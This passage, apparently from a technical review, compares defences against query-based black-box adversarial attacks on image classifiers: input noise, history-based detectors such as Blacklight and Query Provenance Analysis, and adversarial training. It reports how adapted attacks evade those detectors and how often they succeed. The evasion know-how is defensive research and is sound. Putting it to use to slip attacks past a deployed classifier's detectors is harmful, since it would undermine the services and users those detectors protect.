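If the boundary is flat, input noise of 0.02 per number moves an image only about 0.02 towards or away from it, so labels are unreliable only very close to the boundary. The noise therefore has little effect on most early binary search queries and mainly disrupts the short probes. For a CIFAR-10 image at a distance of 1 from the boundary, HopSkipJump's default probe moves the image about 0.000006 towards or away from it, far less than the noise does. PopSkipJump's probes are about 1,700 times longer, and the extra length hardly affected the results on networks without noise.

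PopSkipJump concludes that several randomised defences, including input noise and random cropping, offer "almost no extra robustness" against an attack designed for them. In its tests, randomness increased the number of queries an attack needed but did not move the adversarial examples farther from the original inputs. Qin et al. and Dashtbani et al. report large benefits from randomness, but they stopped most tests at 10,000 queries, while PopSkipJump may use a million when the noise is strong.

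### Recognising an attack from its history

The gradient estimation phase leaves clusters of closely related images in the service's records, and the binary search phase leaves them along a line. Earlier detectors, such as Blacklight and PIHA, flag a query if it is too similar to any single earlier one. They worked well against NES and HopSkipJump but missed most queries from SurFree, which makes larger moves instead of probing around a point. On ImageNet, their detection coverage for SurFree was 5 and 6 per cent.

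Query Provenance Analysis, the detector by Li and colleagues, analyses groups of queries. It reduces each image to a set of hash values and measures the similarity of two images as the share of values they have in common. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity is higher than is usual between unrelated images. The queries in an attack form a large connected graph, while most ordinary queries remain unlinked.

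The detector scores each graph by adding up the similarities of its links. Suppose an attacker sends 15 images, and each one after the first has a similarity of 0.2 to an earlier one. The 14 links add up to 2.8, while two nearly identical holiday photographs with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.9. A detector that flags any single similarity above 0.5 would flag the photographs and miss the attack.

A statistical test picks out graphs with unusually high scores, and a small neural network then classifies them by shape as coming from an attack or not. The second stage is important because, without it, the false-alarm rate in tests with HopSkipJump averaged 5.3 per cent.

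Li and colleagues tested the complete system on six attacks and four datasets, with attack queries making up 1 per cent of the traffic. Coverage averaged 96 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for Blacklight, and the false-alarm rate averaged 0.04 per cent, compared with 0.77 per cent. The system took about 20 queries to detect an attack and Blacklight took 5, but most attacks need hundreds or thousands. On video frames of faces, which are naturally similar, the false-alarm rate was 0.23 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for Blacklight.

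Even a false-positive rate of 0.04 per cent can be a problem if attacks are rare. When 1 query in 100 belongs to an attack, 10,000 queries produce about 96 correct alarms and 4 false ones. When only 1 in 10,000 does, a million queries produce the same 96 correct alarms but about 400 false ones. A service that suspends accounts automatically would then mostly suspend innocent customers.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, reduce false alarms by checking the model's scores as well as query similarity. Their detector first collects similar queries, then tests whether the score of the first image's class depends on its earlier values. It should depend on them during an attack, because the attacker bases each query on previous answers. The defender can use the scores even if the service returns only labels.

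Lee and colleagues tested their detector on 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones for each of two datasets. The harmless sequences included camera stills and noisy copies of one image. The detector flagged every attack and no harmless sequence. Blacklight with its default settings also caught every attack, but flagged about 190 of the 300 harmless sequences. In a harder test with attack queries scattered through other traffic, their detector's false-alarm rate on ImageNet averaged 6 per cent. Slow changes in a real scene, such as fading daylight, could also make the scores of harmless queries depend on earlier scores.

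### When the attacker adapts

The main objection to all these results is that they overstate the protection, because they were measured with standard attacks and an attacker who knows about a defence can change the attack. An older defence called AAA, for example, distorts scores by a fixed rule so that some improvements look like failures. The standard Square Attack succeeded against it on 46 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and used 115 queries on average. A version that Dashtbani and colleagues adapted to the rule succeeded on 81 per cent, but needed about 2,900 queries on average.

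In tests by Li and colleagues, adapted attacks also had average success rates of 78 per cent against Blacklight and 88 per cent against PIHA, two earlier history-based detectors.

The defenders reply that an attack can make individual queries look less alike but can't easily hide that they are part of the same attack. Adapted attacks succeeded against Query Provenance Analysis in only 4 per cent of cases on average. The highest rate was 20 per cent, for Square Attack on CIFAR-10, where it sometimes succeeds within ten queries, before the detector has enough queries to analyse. The adapted attacks could react to the detector's decisions, but they were designed for systems that compare single queries. An attack designed to keep the graph score low would be a harder test.

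Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who waits for the detector to clear its records, which it does every 24 hours. They calculate that an average attack of 6,721 queries would take 333 days at 20 queries a day. But in their own tests without a defence, SurFree needed only 167 queries on CIFAR-10, which would take just over a week at that rate.

Lee and colleagues argue that changes large enough to escape their similarity check would ruin the attack. In their tests, adapted versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack never succeeded within 50,000 queries. But on CIFAR-10 the same versions also never succeeded against Blacklight, although Li and colleagues had measured success rates of 82 and 98 per cent against it. Lee and colleagues' adapted attacks were apparently much weaker than Li and colleagues', at least on that dataset.

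Adapting to a random defence takes more queries. Dashtbani and colleagues concede that repeating queries enough times could remove the effect of random scaling, but point out that the repeats would make the attack easier to detect. Random defences and detection-based defences could therefore support each other, since repeated queries with the same image are the easiest pattern to recognise.

### Hiding the boundary or moving it

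Noise, scaling and detection make queries less informative or cut them off, but they leave the model's adversarial examples in place. Adversarial training changes the model by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels, which tends to move the decision boundary farther from ordinary images. An attacker then needs a larger perturbation, even with perfect information.

Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches on a CIFAR-10 network and let the attacker choose each attack's probe length and number of repeats. The table shows the model's accuracy on ordinary images and the share of attacks that failed.

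| Defence | Accuracy | NES | Bandit | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 5% | 48% | 23% | 12% |
| Fine-tuning and noise of 0.05 | 92.4% | 52% | 84% | 41% | 38% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 81% | 62% | 48% | 50% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 84% | 89% | 74% | 73% |

Noise of 0.02 seldom stopped NES once the attacker could adjust the probe, but it raised the average number of queries in a successful attack from about 470 to about 840. Adversarial training did better than noise against Square Attack, which depends less on small differences, and combining the two worked best against all four attacks. PuriDefense also worked better when combined with adversarial training. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack, accuracy was about 67 per cent with adversarial training alone, 68 per cent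 with PuriDefense alone and 79 per cent with both.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and reduces accuracy, especially on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 74.9 to 61.6 per cent in the comparison by Qin and colleagues. Adding noise to a deployed model takes almost no effort, but it protects only against attackers who depend on the model's answers. The comparison left out attacks that use surrogate models. An attacker who builds an adversarial example on a surrogate may need only one query to the target, which is too few for noise to disrupt the attack or for a detector to recognise it.
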